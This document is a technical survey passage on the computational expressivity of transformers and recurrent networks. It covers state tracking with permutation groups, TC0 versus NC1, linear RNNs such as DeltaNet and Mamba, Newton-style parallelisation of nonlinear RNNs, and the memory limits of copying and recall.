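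The scan works for any finite automaton because each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and function composition is associative. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) studies shortcuts, which are networks that simulate n steps of an automaton with far fewer than n layers. The paper proves that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows like log n, and that many have one whose depth does not grow with n.

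The game with three objects has a constant-depth shortcut. Every permutation of three objects is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, possibly followed by a swap of places 1 and 2. To compose a sequence of them, a network can proceed in two stages:

1. At each position, find out whether the number of swaps before it is even or odd.
2. Add up the rotations, counting each as positive if the number of earlier swaps is even and negative if it is odd. Then take the remainder after division by 3.

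For instance, "rotate by one, swap, rotate by one" gives a total rotation of 1 − 1 = 0, so only the swap remains. ABC becomes CAB, then ACB, then BAC, which is ABC with the first two letters swapped. Both stages only count and take remainders, which constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do.

This approach depends on breaking the group into parts that a network can handle by counting. Mathematicians call a group solvable if this is possible. One test for solvability uses the pattern from Barrington's proof: do X, then Y, then X backwards, then Y backwards. Each round applies the pattern to the results of the previous round. With three objects, the first round produces only rotations, and the second leaves every object in place because the order of rotations does not matter. With four objects, every object is back in place after three rounds. With five objects, some results still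 move objects after any number of rounds, which is why Barrington could nest AND gates to any depth. The word "solvable" comes from algebra, where the fact that S5 is not solvable explains why equations of degree five have no general solution formula.

Krohn and Rhodes proved that every automaton breaks down into flip-flops and machines that permute their states. If all the groups of permutations involved are solvable, the automaton has a constant-depth shortcut. This covers the star-free languages, parity, counting modulo any fixed number, and the shell game with up to four objects. The depth depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string. However, Liu and colleagues construct a separate network for each length, so their theorem does not give a single set of weights that works at all lengths.

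If one of the groups is not solvable, Barrington's theorem implies that there is no constant-depth shortcut unless TC0 = NC1. The smallest such group is A5, which consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps.

### The number of layers in experiments

Merrill and colleagues tested whether this distinction also matters in training. They used three groups with 60 elements each, so that the models had the same number of possible answers for each group. The first is A5. The second combines A4, the even permutations of four objects, with addition modulo 5, and is solvable even though the order of operations matters. The third is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter.

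They trained networks of different depths on sequences of different lengths and recorded how many layers each kind of network needed to reach 90% accuracy. A simple RNN could compose permutations in A5 with one layer. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and so did S4 and Mamba, which are both linear RNNs. A linear RNN whose matrix depends on the current symbol also learned the task with one layer. The next section explains why these linear models differ.

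The results for A5 fit the theory, but transformers also did worse than RNNs on the easier groups. Merrill and colleagues say it is unknown whether the networks can express solutions for these groups. Liu and colleagues partly resolve this for transformers by proving that constant-depth solutions exist for solvable groups at each input length. Training, and not only expressivity, therefore probably limited the transformers. If so, training may also explain their failure on A5, and the experiment cannot show that the complexity-theoretic limit caused it.

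### Two mechanisms in trained transformers

How a transformer succeeds at this task is a separate question. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied transformers that they had trained or fine-tuned to give the arrangement after each permutation in a sequence. They considered four possible algorithms:

- **Sequential.** Each layer adds one more permutation to the running result.
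- **Parallel.** A constant number of layers computes all the answers, as in the solution for three objects.
- **Associative.** Each layer doubles the number of permutations covered, as in the scan.
- **Parity-associative.** The model first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the arrangements. It then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

To tell the algorithms apart, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the correct arrangement from the vectors in a given layer. For a sequence of 64 permutations, a probe at layer 5 should be right at about 5 positions if the algorithm is sequential and about 32 if it is associative. If the algorithm is parallel, probes should be right at every position after a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the sequence.

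Probes show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore also ran each model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. In one layer, they replaced the vectors at the first few positions with those from the other run, and checked whether the final answer changed to match. In a scan over eight permutations, the effect of the first one moves from position 1 to positions 2, 4 and 8 as it passes through the layers. The number of positions they have to replace should therefore double with each layer.

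Across a range of model sizes, architectures and pretraining methods, the models consistently learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no evidence of sequential or fully parallel computation, even where a transformer could in theory implement it. The parallel algorithm for three objects needs fewer layers on long sequences, so training again did not produce an existing shallow solution.

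Which of the two algorithms a model learned depended heavily on chance. Each algorithm had its own pattern of sudden drops in the training loss. Li and colleagues could steer a model towards one of them by first training it on a task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity. The algorithm sometimes made a large difference to performance on long sequences, because models that started with parity had trouble carrying out the rest of the scan reliably. The vectors these models used for the rest of the scan varied from run to run, and their method for combining the vectors may have relied partly on memorised cases.

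Transformers learned parity badly in the experiments described earlier, so it is surprising that these models would learn it as a convenient first step. One possible reason is that they received a correct answer after every permutation, so they could learn parity on short prefixes first. Most models in the earlier experiments received only one yes-or-no label for the whole string. Parity can also be useful during training even if what the models learn does not generalise far beyond the training lengths.

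These results make the limit on fixed depth look less severe in practice. If each round of a scan takes one layer, 12 layers are enough for 4,096 permutations, and doubling the length requires only one more layer. If each round takes two layers, 12 layers are enough for 64. A model could therefore fail well before the theoretical limit, or do well at every length tested. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may use similar mechanisms for text, code and games, since fine-tuning sometimes reuses circuits that a model already has, but they did not show this for ordinary text.

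### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have settled whether TC0 and NC1 are equal. A proof that they differ would also show that TC0 differs from P, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed that question as open in August.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that QAC0, a quantum counterpart of AC0, does not contain parity. This extends the kind of limit that applies to unique hard attention, but it does not concern circuits with majority gates. The release contains no result on TC0 and NC1, but this is weak evidence about how hard the question is, because OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

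The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not settle the question, because circuits that add and multiply may be much weaker than circuits of logical gates. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the new theorem does not imply the corresponding statement for logical gates, which is about circuits whose depth grows like (log n)². Proving that statement would not separate TC0 from NC1 either, because circuits of this depth can compute everything in both classes. Fortnow concludes that the VP ≠ VNP result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

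A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because both classes lie inside P and could be equal even if NP is larger than P.

The autumn's results are also a reason for caution about conjectures that most theorists believe. The exponential time hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, needs time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. In October OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. Aaronson responded by lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The refutation is about search time, while TC0 and NC1 differ in circuit depth, so it does not directly weaken the case that these two classes are different.

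The limit on transformers in the shell game therefore depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. A proof of that assumption would establish the limit for all fixed-depth transformers with log precision. If instead TC0 = NC1, constant-depth circuits for the game exist, and transformers whose vectors grow polynomially with the input could solve it in a fixed number of layers. Such transformers might still be far too large to build, and the scan, with its few extra layers, could remain the better method.

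## Matrix products and sorted graphs: recurrent networks that can and cannot run in parallel

A scan can solve the shell game in about log₂ n rounds because any sequence of permutations composes into a single permutation. A recurrent network can run in parallel the same way if its updates compose into something equally compact, as linear updates do.

A linear RNN computes hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where the matrix Aₜ and the vector bₜ may depend on the current token but not on the state. Starting from h₀ = 0, three steps give:

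h₃ = A₃A₂b₁ + A₃b₂ + b₃

The first two updates are equivalent to one update with the matrix A₂A₁ and the vector A₂b₁ + b₂. This pair takes up no more space than A₁ and b₁, and the same is true for any number of updates. A scan can therefore compute all n states in about log₂ n rounds.

Nonlinear updates usually become more complicated when composed. For example, composing two polynomials of degree k generally produces one of degree k² (Farsang, Hasani and colleagues, 2026, *Riccati State Space Models*). If each update squares the state and adds a number, ten updates compose into a polynomial of degree 1,024. A table listing an update's result for every possible state would stay the same size under composition, but for a state of 32 numbers with 16 bits each, it would need 2⁵¹² entries.

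Even linear updates take a lot of computation to compose. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices takes about 2.1 million multiplications, while applying one to a vector takes 16,384. Designers therefore restrict the matrices to forms that take less computation to multiply, and these restrictions largely determine what a linear RNN can compute.

### From Mamba to DeltaNet

S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, so the products in its unrolled form are powers of A. Mamba's matrices change with the token but are diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier and doesn't affect the others. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product at log precision. S4 and Mamba therefore have the same upper bound as transformers and cannot solve the shell game at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

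The linear RNN that learned the shell game with one layer in the 2024 experiments had no such restriction, so its matrix could be that of the current permutation. Mamba's nonlinearity between layers does not provide this ability. To do so, a nonlinearity would have to act on the state at every step, and the scan would then no longer work.

Mamba also has trouble with parity, which is in TC0. Its multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so on a long string of 1s its state settles or moves steadily in one direction, while the correct answer keeps alternating. A multiplier of −1 would make the state alternate too. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a linear RNN at finite precision cannot recognise parity if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are real and not negative. An eigenvalue is the factor by which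 a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line.

DeltaNet, another linear RNN, uses non-diagonal matrices that are still quick to multiply. They have the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number, both computed from the current token. The matrix multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so the matrix can only shrink or erase that part.

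Suppose the state has two entries and k = (1, −1)/√2. Then kkᵀ has the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and the choice of β makes the following difference:

| β | Matrix I − βkkᵀ (rows) | Effect on the state (3, 7) | Eigenvalue along k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½), (½, ½) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (7, 3) | −1 |

With β = 1, the update replaces both entries by their average, and no later step can recover which was larger, whereas β = 2 swaps them and loses no information. Grazzi and colleagues therefore let β range from 0 to 2, which adds no computation. A single layer can then follow any sequence of swaps. A permutation of five objects may need four swaps, so the network needs a product of up to four such matrices for each token. With enough of these products and layers, linear RNNs can recognise every regular language, although the number of layers the construction needs may grow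 exponentially with the number of states in the automaton.

To test the change, Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluated them on strings of up to 256. On parity, the change raised both Mamba and DeltaNet from chance to perfect accuracy. In the shell game with five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet learned the version that allows only swaps, but with arbitrary permutations, every model failed before length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet track about 50 permutations. A DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters also trained stably with the wider range. It modelled ordinary text about as well as the original and did better on code and mathematics.

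RWKV-7 (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*) replaces the identity matrix with a general diagonal matrix and subtracts a slightly more flexible product of two vectors. Permutation-diagonal networks instead use matrices that move the entries of the state to new places and rescale them, so each matrix can represent a permutation directly.

### Multiplying matrices

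DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can do more than simulate a finite automaton, because their states hold numbers that can grow. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, describe the power of these models using arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract or multiply two integers. A language is in the class PNC1 if polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, output a positive number for exactly the strings in the language. PNC1 contains NC1 and lies inside L.

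Every linear RNN recognises a language in PNC1, whatever its matrices and even at polynomial precision. Shallow circuits can compute each matrix from its token, a tree of multiplications can combine the matrices in pairs, and a final step checks whether the output is positive.

The bound is tight for DeltaNet and RWKV-7, because both can solve iterated matrix multiplication, a PNC1-complete problem. The input is a list of n 3×3 matrices with entries −1, 0 or 1. The task is to multiply them in order and decide whether the top-left entry of the product is positive. If every input entry is 1, each entry in the product of 1,000 matrices is 3⁹⁹⁹, which takes 1,584 bits to write. An exact solution therefore needs far more than log precision.

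A network with unrestricted matrices could do this in one layer. DeltaNet can't apply an arbitrary matrix in one step, so Merrill and colleagues use four layers. The first three read the input in blocks of 78 matrices, or 702 tokens, and for each block look up a sequence of 694 permitted steps with the same combined effect. The fourth layer carries out these steps while the next block arrives.

The look-up depends on the last 1,404 tokens, which have about 10⁶⁷⁰ possible combinations. This number does not grow with n, so the proof is valid, but nobody could build the network. The construction also needs updates that can enlarge the state, and no update can do so when β is between 0 and 2 and k has length 1, the limits that keep training stable. The theorem therefore shows what the general form of these networks can express, but trained models may use only part of it.

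Permutation-diagonal networks remain in NC1 because the product of their matrices is again one rearrangement and one rescaling, which circuits can compute separately. These networks can solve the shell game, but not iterated matrix multiplication unless NC1 = PNC1.

### Following a path through a sorted graph

Nonlinear RNNs with log precision can solve an L-complete problem that linear ones probably cannot. The problem, which Merrill and colleagues call sorted deterministic graph connectivity, is to decide whether a path in a graph leads from a start node to a target node. The graph consists of numbered nodes joined by one-way edges. Each node has at most one outgoing edge, no edge leads to a lower-numbered node, and the input lists the edges in order of their starting nodes.

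Suppose the start is node 1, the target is node 5, and the edges are 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 4→6. An RNN only has to store the node it has reached. It moves from 1 to 3 at the first edge, ignores the second, moves to 5 at the third and ignores the fourth, so the target is reachable. If 3→5 came before 1→3, a single pass would miss the path.

The input encodes each node's number in unary, as a run of that many symbols. The RNN counts down from its current node's number while it reads the start of an edge. If the count ends at 0, the edge starts at the current node, and the RNN counts up to the number of the node where the edge ends. Otherwise, it restores the old value from a second counter. The counts never exceed the length of the input, so log precision is enough.

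This task is L-complete, though it may seem too simple to be. The proof starts from the same problem on graphs whose edges may lead backwards, which was already known to be L-complete. It places many copies of the graph in a row and redirects each edge to the next copy, so that every edge leads forward. Each step along the old path becomes a step into the next copy.

A scan can also solve this problem, but not as quickly as it solves the shell game. Each edge i→j is a function that sends i to j and every other node to itself. A composition of many such functions needs a table with an entry for every node, while a permutation of five objects needs only five. With two-input gates, each look-up in a table of n entries takes about log₂ n levels, and the scan needs about log₂ n rounds, so the total depth is proportional to (log n)².

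The same method works for any log-precision RNN, with one table entry for each possible state. The tables have polynomial size but would be too large to use for a realistic network. No one has found a method with substantially lower depth for any L-complete problem. If none exists, some nonlinear RNNs must take longer to run in parallel than any linear RNN.

One limit on a single linear layer can be proved without assuming any conjecture. If the graph has no edges, the answer is yes exactly when the start and the target are the same node. A table of answers with a row for each start and a column for each target then has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank equals the number of nodes. A linear layer's state has a fixed size, which limits the rank of any such table it can produce. The layer therefore cannot produce this table when the graph has too many nodes. The proof covers the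 linear state but not the nonlinear steps after it.

### Turing machines at higher precision

With polynomial precision, nonlinear RNNs can solve P-complete problems. The proof builds on Siegelmann and Sontag's method from the 1990s, which stores a stack of bits in one number s. An empty stack is s = 1. To push a bit v, the network replaces s with v + s/2. The top bit is 1 if s is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. To remove it, the network subtracts it from s and doubles the result.

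Pushing 1 onto an empty stack gives 1.5, and then pushing 0 gives 0.75. Since 0.75 is below 1, the top bit is 0. Popping the 0 returns the value to 1.5, and popping the 1 returns it to 1, which represents the empty stack. Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the machine's current position. The RNN performs one step per token, so a long computation needs blank tokens after the input. If such a network could always run in polylogarithmic time on polynomially many processors, NC would equal P.

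This result is less relevant in practice, because storing a stack of 1,000 bits takes a number with about 1,000 bits. If the number of bits is fixed instead, linear and nonlinear RNNs are both finite automata, so the gap between PNC1 and L no longer separates them. As with transformers, log precision probably describes RNNs best at practical sequence lengths.

### Depth at current context lengths

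Merrill and colleagues compare the networks using circuits whose gates have two inputs, which they consider closer to real hardware than gates with unlimited inputs. Arithmetic gates need some extra depth in these circuits, because the circuit must break large numbers into bits. The best known method has depth O(log n log\* n), where log\* n is the number of times the logarithm must be taken to reach 1 or less. Merrill and colleagues put log\* n at 3 for texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, which fits natural logarithms (base 2 gives 4 or 5).

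| Network | Class | Depth grows like | At 64K tokens | At 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | TC0 | log n | 16 | 20 |
| Permutation-diagonal RNN | NC1 | log n | 16 | 20 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | log n log\* n | 48 | 60 |
| Nonlinear RNN, log precision | L | (log n)² | 256 | 400 |

These figures leave out constant factors, which could be large and could differ between networks, so they are not predictions of running time. They show how much slower the growth is than with step-by-step processing, which takes a million steps for a million tokens.

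### Experiments on both problems

Merrill and colleagues trained five kinds of two-layer network on 70,000 examples per task, each with 1 to 100 nodes or matrices. They tested the networks on sizes up to 100, from 101 to 200 and from 201 to 300. In one version of the matrix task, the networks had to compute an entry of the product modulo a fixed prime, and in the other they had to determine whether the top-left entry of the exact product was zero.

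| Network | Sorted graphs | Matrices modulo a prime | Exact matrix products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear RNN | Near-perfect at all sizes | Near-perfect to 100, moderately lower beyond | Near-perfect at all sizes |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | High to 100, much lower beyond | Near-perfect to 100, moderately lower beyond | Near-perfect at all sizes |
| Mamba | High to 100, much lower beyond | Poor at all sizes | Well below the best, but better on longer inputs |
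| Transformer | High to 100, much lower beyond | Poor at all sizes | Fell sharply beyond 100 |

The pattern agrees with the theory, but the tasks differed slightly from those in the theorems. There are only finitely many possible matrices modulo a fixed prime, so a finite automaton can do the modular task, which makes it closer to the shell game than to a PNC1-complete problem. In the exact version, a network can sometimes determine that an entry is not zero without computing its value, for example because the entry is odd. This may be why accuracy stayed high even though the numbers grew beyond what the networks could store.

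Each graph in the experiment consisted of two separate paths, and the networks had to decide whether the first and last nodes lay on the same path. This special case may be easier than the general problem. All five networks did well up to size 100, so the linear RNNs and the transformer learned the task on graphs up to that size but failed to generalise to larger ones. As with the flip-flop, training may explain this failure just as well as expressivity does.

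### The parallelism tradeoff after linear RNNs

In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Permutation-diagonal networks are the clearest counterexample. With two-input gates, transformers and permutation-diagonal networks both need depth proportional to log n, but permutation-diagonal networks can solve the shell game, which transformers cannot do unless TC0 = NC1. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can do still more with slightly more depth.

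The original principle is easier to defend if depth is measured in majority gates with unlimited inputs. Transformers then need only constant depth, while a network that solves the shell game needs more unless TC0 = NC1. But real processors cannot add a million numbers in one step, so measuring depth in two-input gates seems fairer. By that measure, transformers are not on the frontier between parallelism and expressivity, because other designs can solve more sequential problems in nearly the same time.

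This comparison leaves out memory. A linear RNN has to fit the whole text into a state of fixed size, which puts it at a disadvantage on other tasks. A version of the tradeoff also remains between linear and nonlinear RNNs, because nonlinear RNNs are more expressive but probably take longer to run in parallel, by a factor of about log n. Merrill and colleagues say it is an open question whether the extra expressivity is worth the extra time in practice.

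### Newton's method for nonlinear RNNs

Researchers have known for fifty years that some recurrences are harder to parallelise than others. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, traces the scan to a 1973 method for the ILLIAC IV, an early parallel computer. In 1975, Hyafil and Kung showed that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but not, in general, those that apply rational functions of degree above one. In 2023, two groups combined the scan with Newton's method, a standard way of solving nonlinear equations. One group named its method DEER (*Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, 2023).

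The method treats all n states as unknowns and improves them together:

1. Guess every state, for instance by setting them all to 0.
2. At each position, replace the nonlinear update with the linear function that best matches it near the guessed previous state.
3. The network is now a linear RNN, so a scan can compute all its states.
4. Use these states as the new guess, and repeat until they stop changing.

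The table shows this for a one-number RNN with the update hₜ = tanh(0.5hₜ₋₁ + 1).

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0.762 | 0.922 | 0.955 | 0.962 |
| After two passes | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| Exact values | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.895 |

Each pass makes at least one more state exact, so n passes are always enough. But n passes would take longer than running the network in order, so the method is useful only if a few passes suffice. In the original benchmark, evaluating a million steps took 15 milliseconds instead of 8.7 seconds. That RNN's state was a single number, which is the most favourable case.

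The number of passes depends on how the network responds to small changes in its state. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small change grows or fades. If the exponent is negative, changes fade and about log n passes are enough. Each pass takes about log n rounds, so the total time grows as (log n)², as in the theory of L-complete problems. If small changes grow, the method needs too many passes to be worthwhile.

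The other condition is that the linear approximations must take little memory to store and little computation to multiply. For a state of d numbers, each one is a d × d matrix, called the Jacobian. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) avoided storing and multiplying full matrices by redesigning the GRU and the LSTM so that the numbers in the state do not influence one another within a layer. Three passes were enough in every case they tried, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple sequential version. Computing the gradients for training is already a linear problem, so it needs only one scan.

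Danieli and colleagues used ParaRNN to train nonlinear RNNs of about 7 billion parameters. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, where lower means better text prediction. Both did better than a transformer (9.55) but worse than Mamba2 (8.62). In single-layer tests, both RNNs solved parity and Mamba2 did not. This is weak evidence that nonlinearity is necessary, since Grazzi and colleagues' linear networks also solve parity once they have negative eigenvalues. It is unclear how much of a general nonlinear RNN's power remains when the parts of its state cannot interact.

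Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *M²RNN* and add that nobody knows in advance how many passes a new design will need. They run their own nonlinear RNN step by step, and argue that earlier nonlinear RNNs did badly at language modelling because their states were too small, not because they were nonlinear. The state in M²RNN is a matrix instead of a vector. In an existing model that mixes recurrence with attention, replacing just one layer with an M²RNN layer gave most of the benefit and slowed training very little.

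### Cheaper passes and other shortcuts

Several groups have tried to reduce the computation Newton's method needs or make it more reliable. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) keeps only the diagonal of the Jacobian in one version and limits the size of each update in another. *Parallel Broyden Methods for Efficiently Evaluating Nonlinear State Space Models* (2026) adds a correction to the diagonal that captures some of the interactions between parts of the state. In one test with 100,000 steps, its accelerated version ran 7 times faster than sequential evaluation and 5.5 times faster than the full Newton method. Where the Jacobian was easy to compute, however, each pass of the Broyden method took about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 1 millisecond for the diagonal method.

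Farsang and colleagues avoid repeated passes by choosing a nonlinear update, x → (ax + b)/(cx + d), that can be composed exactly by multiplying 2 × 2 matrices. The update is a rational function of degree one, so Hyafil and Kung's limit does not apply. The network needs only one scan, which cut running time by 22–33% compared with a similar network that needs several passes. But each state is a ratio of two numbers that a linear RNN could compute, so the update probably does not let the network compute anything outside PNC1.

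Another design uses a small neural network as its memory and trains it on each token as it reads. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) runs this in parallel by guessing all the memory's training updates and refining the guesses, much as DEER does with states. At 4,000 tokens, two refinements were as accurate as an earlier approximation and 32 times faster, and a full model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times faster. The model differs slightly between training and text generation, because training stops after a few refinements while generation uses the exact updates.

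*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) uses a transformer to determine what the RNN should store at each position. The RNN then learns each update separately, so all positions can be trained at once. These targets are subject to the transformer's limits, and the RNN needs a further training phase to go beyond those limits. It also needs a sequential phase, in which it runs on its own states, to stop small errors from building up.

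A sequential RNN also takes less time to train if each step is shorter. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, 2026) compared networks with and without a state carried from step to step, using about the same amount of computation per step for both. On a puzzle game and on text, the recurrent networks did best with two to four layers, while the networks without a carried state kept improving with more layers. Recurrent networks can continue a computation at the next step, so they may need fewer layers per step. The language models were trained on only about a billion tokens, so the result may not hold at larger scales.

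## Copying and look-up: what access to every position buys

In the shell game, a recurrent network only has to store the current arrangement of five objects. Copying can take far more memory. If a network reads 1,000 random bits and then has to write them out again, it needs a hidden state of at least 1,000 bits, because once it has read the input, it can use only what that state contains. A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ values, so if b is below 1,000, at least two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs lead to the same state. The network then writes the same output for both, and at least one of the copies is wrong.

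A recurrent model whose state is even slightly too small to hold a random string will almost always fail to copy it. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that the chance of copying a random string correctly is at most the number of possible states divided by the number of possible strings. With 990 bits of state and 1,000 random bits, this is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The theorem holds for any number of weights and any computation inside each update, so it covers both linear and nonlinear RNNs. Adding layers helps only by adding state. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas et al., 2026) proves that one recurrent layer can replace a stack of them, using no more bits of state than the stack has in total.

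The same limit applies to recognising the language of strings w#w, where w is any string of bits. After reading w, an RNN must be in a different state for each w of a given length, because the rest of the input correctly completes only one of them. An RNN with a fixed number of bits of state therefore cannot recognise this language at every length.

A transformer can avoid the limit because it keeps vectors for every earlier position. Its memory therefore grows in proportion to the input, but the counting argument shows that any network that copies needs such growth. Jelassi and colleagues note that a transformer's memory use for copying is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

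### Copying by matching patterns

To copy a string, a transformer has to find its place in the original each time it writes a token. It can do this by looking for the last few tokens it wrote. Suppose the input is "bacad" and the network has written "ba" so far. In the first layer, each position collects the two tokens before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | c | a | d |
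| Two tokens before it | none | b | ba | ac | ca |

In the second layer, the last position searches for its own latest two tokens, "ba". They match position 3, so the network copies the c. The latest two tokens are then "ac", which match position 4, and so on. The first two letters need a separate rule. A one-token pattern would not be enough, because an a comes before both c and d.

The first layer can collect these patterns with heads that average over the last one, two, three or more tokens. For instance, three times the average of the last three tokens minus twice the average of the last two leaves only the third-last token.

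The method fails only if a pattern occurs twice in the string. For random strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, Jelassi and colleagues bound the chance of a repeated pattern of length n by L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters and strings of length 1,000, the bound is about 8% for patterns of five letters and about 1 in 200,000 for patterns of eight. The pattern length, and therefore the network's width, only has to grow with the logarithm of L.

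Jelassi and colleagues then tested whether networks learn to copy. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with about 40 million, on random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model, and the LSTM didn't learn the task. In a second experiment, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters. As the strings grew past that length, Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero accuracy almost immediately, while the transformers declined gradually. A transformer whose heads could be limited to the last few tokens, as in the construction, stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

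That transformer also seems to have learned the method above. When the researchers planted a repeated pattern in the strings, accuracy hardly changed for repeats of up to four letters but fell for repeats of five or more. A network that searches for patterns of about five letters would be expected to behave this way.

### Look-up, and when the question comes first

In associative recall, a text contains pairs of keys and values, and the network has to give the value for one of the keys. Jelassi and colleagues tested a version of this on existing language models trained on ordinary text. They gave Pythia models (which are transformers) and Mamba models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models predicted text slightly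 better than Pythia models of similar size.

The counting argument does not explain this result. Seventy random ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, which would fit into 73 32-bit numbers. Jelassi and colleagues note that the large Mamba models had enough state to store the texts they failed to copy. Recurrent networks therefore seem to have trouble learning to store and retrieve exact text well before they run out of space. The models tested are also old, and later recurrent designs update their states more flexibly.

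Whether transformers or recurrent networks do better can depend on the order of the input. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 30 letters to find a short pattern and write out the letters that follow it. When the pattern came after the string, transformers generalised well to longer strings and recurrent networks did not. When the pattern came first, the recurrent networks generalised perfectly, and did better than transformers that used either of two common ways of handling position. A network that receives the pattern first needs very little memory, because it can ignore everything in the string except the match and the letters that follow. The flip-flop also needs very little memory, and LSTMs generalised better than transformers on it too.

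### Networks with both kinds of memory

Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers, so they can use each for the part of a task it does well. In Cooper and colleagues' version of selective copying, the latest number in the text determines how far back the token to output is. Finding that number is a flip-flop task, which suits a recurrent layer. An attention layer can then fetch the token at that distance. Cooper and colleagues construct a hybrid whose size grows logarithmically with the size of the task and whose working memory grows more slowly than the text.

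They also prove that networks with only one kind of layer need more memory than hybrids. A purely recurrent network must store the whole stretch of text that the look-up might reach. If each attention layer covers only a limited window of recent tokens, the windows must together reach back to the latest number. An ordinary transformer meets this condition because its window is the whole text, so the second bound shows that it needs more memory, not that it fails at the task. In experiments on selective copying and a form of associative recall, hybrids matched or beat non-hybrid networks with six times as many parameters.

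Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, examined the roles of recurrence and attention in two trained hybrids. Qwen3.5-4B has three DeltaNet-type layers for every attention layer, while Falcon-H1-3B runs Mamba and attention side by side. After each model had processed a context, such as a small dictionary, but before it processed the question, the researchers deleted either the recurrent state or the attention cache, which holds the keys and values of the earlier positions.

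With only the attention cache, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at finding a value by its key or an item by its place in a list. With only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero, even for very short lists. When the models were told to answer in a particular language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of normal accuracy, and the attention cache alone preserved about 1%. With only the cache, a model told to answer in French could name French as the required language but still answered in English.

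Deleting one memory puts a model in a condition absent from its training, which might have caused some of these failures. The researchers therefore also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language required by the second.

The recurrent state keeps some information about the words in a list. After reading "bed", "pillow", "dream" and similar words, models with only the recurrent state tended to report that "sleep" had been in the list. As with the phone book, short lists would easily fit into the state, and recurrent models without attention show at least partial recall on such tasks. Hybrids therefore probably fail completely because they learned in training to retrieve exact items with attention, which was easier than using the recurrent state.

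### Smaller descriptions of the same language

Access to earlier positions can also make a network much smaller. At fixed precision, RNNs recognise all regular languages, while transformers with rightmost hard attention recognise only the star-free ones. But Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that for some star-free languages the transformer can be exponentially smaller than any RNN and doubly exponentially smaller than any finite automaton. They measure size by the number of bits needed to write down the network or automaton, and for RNNs they also count the precision of the numbers.

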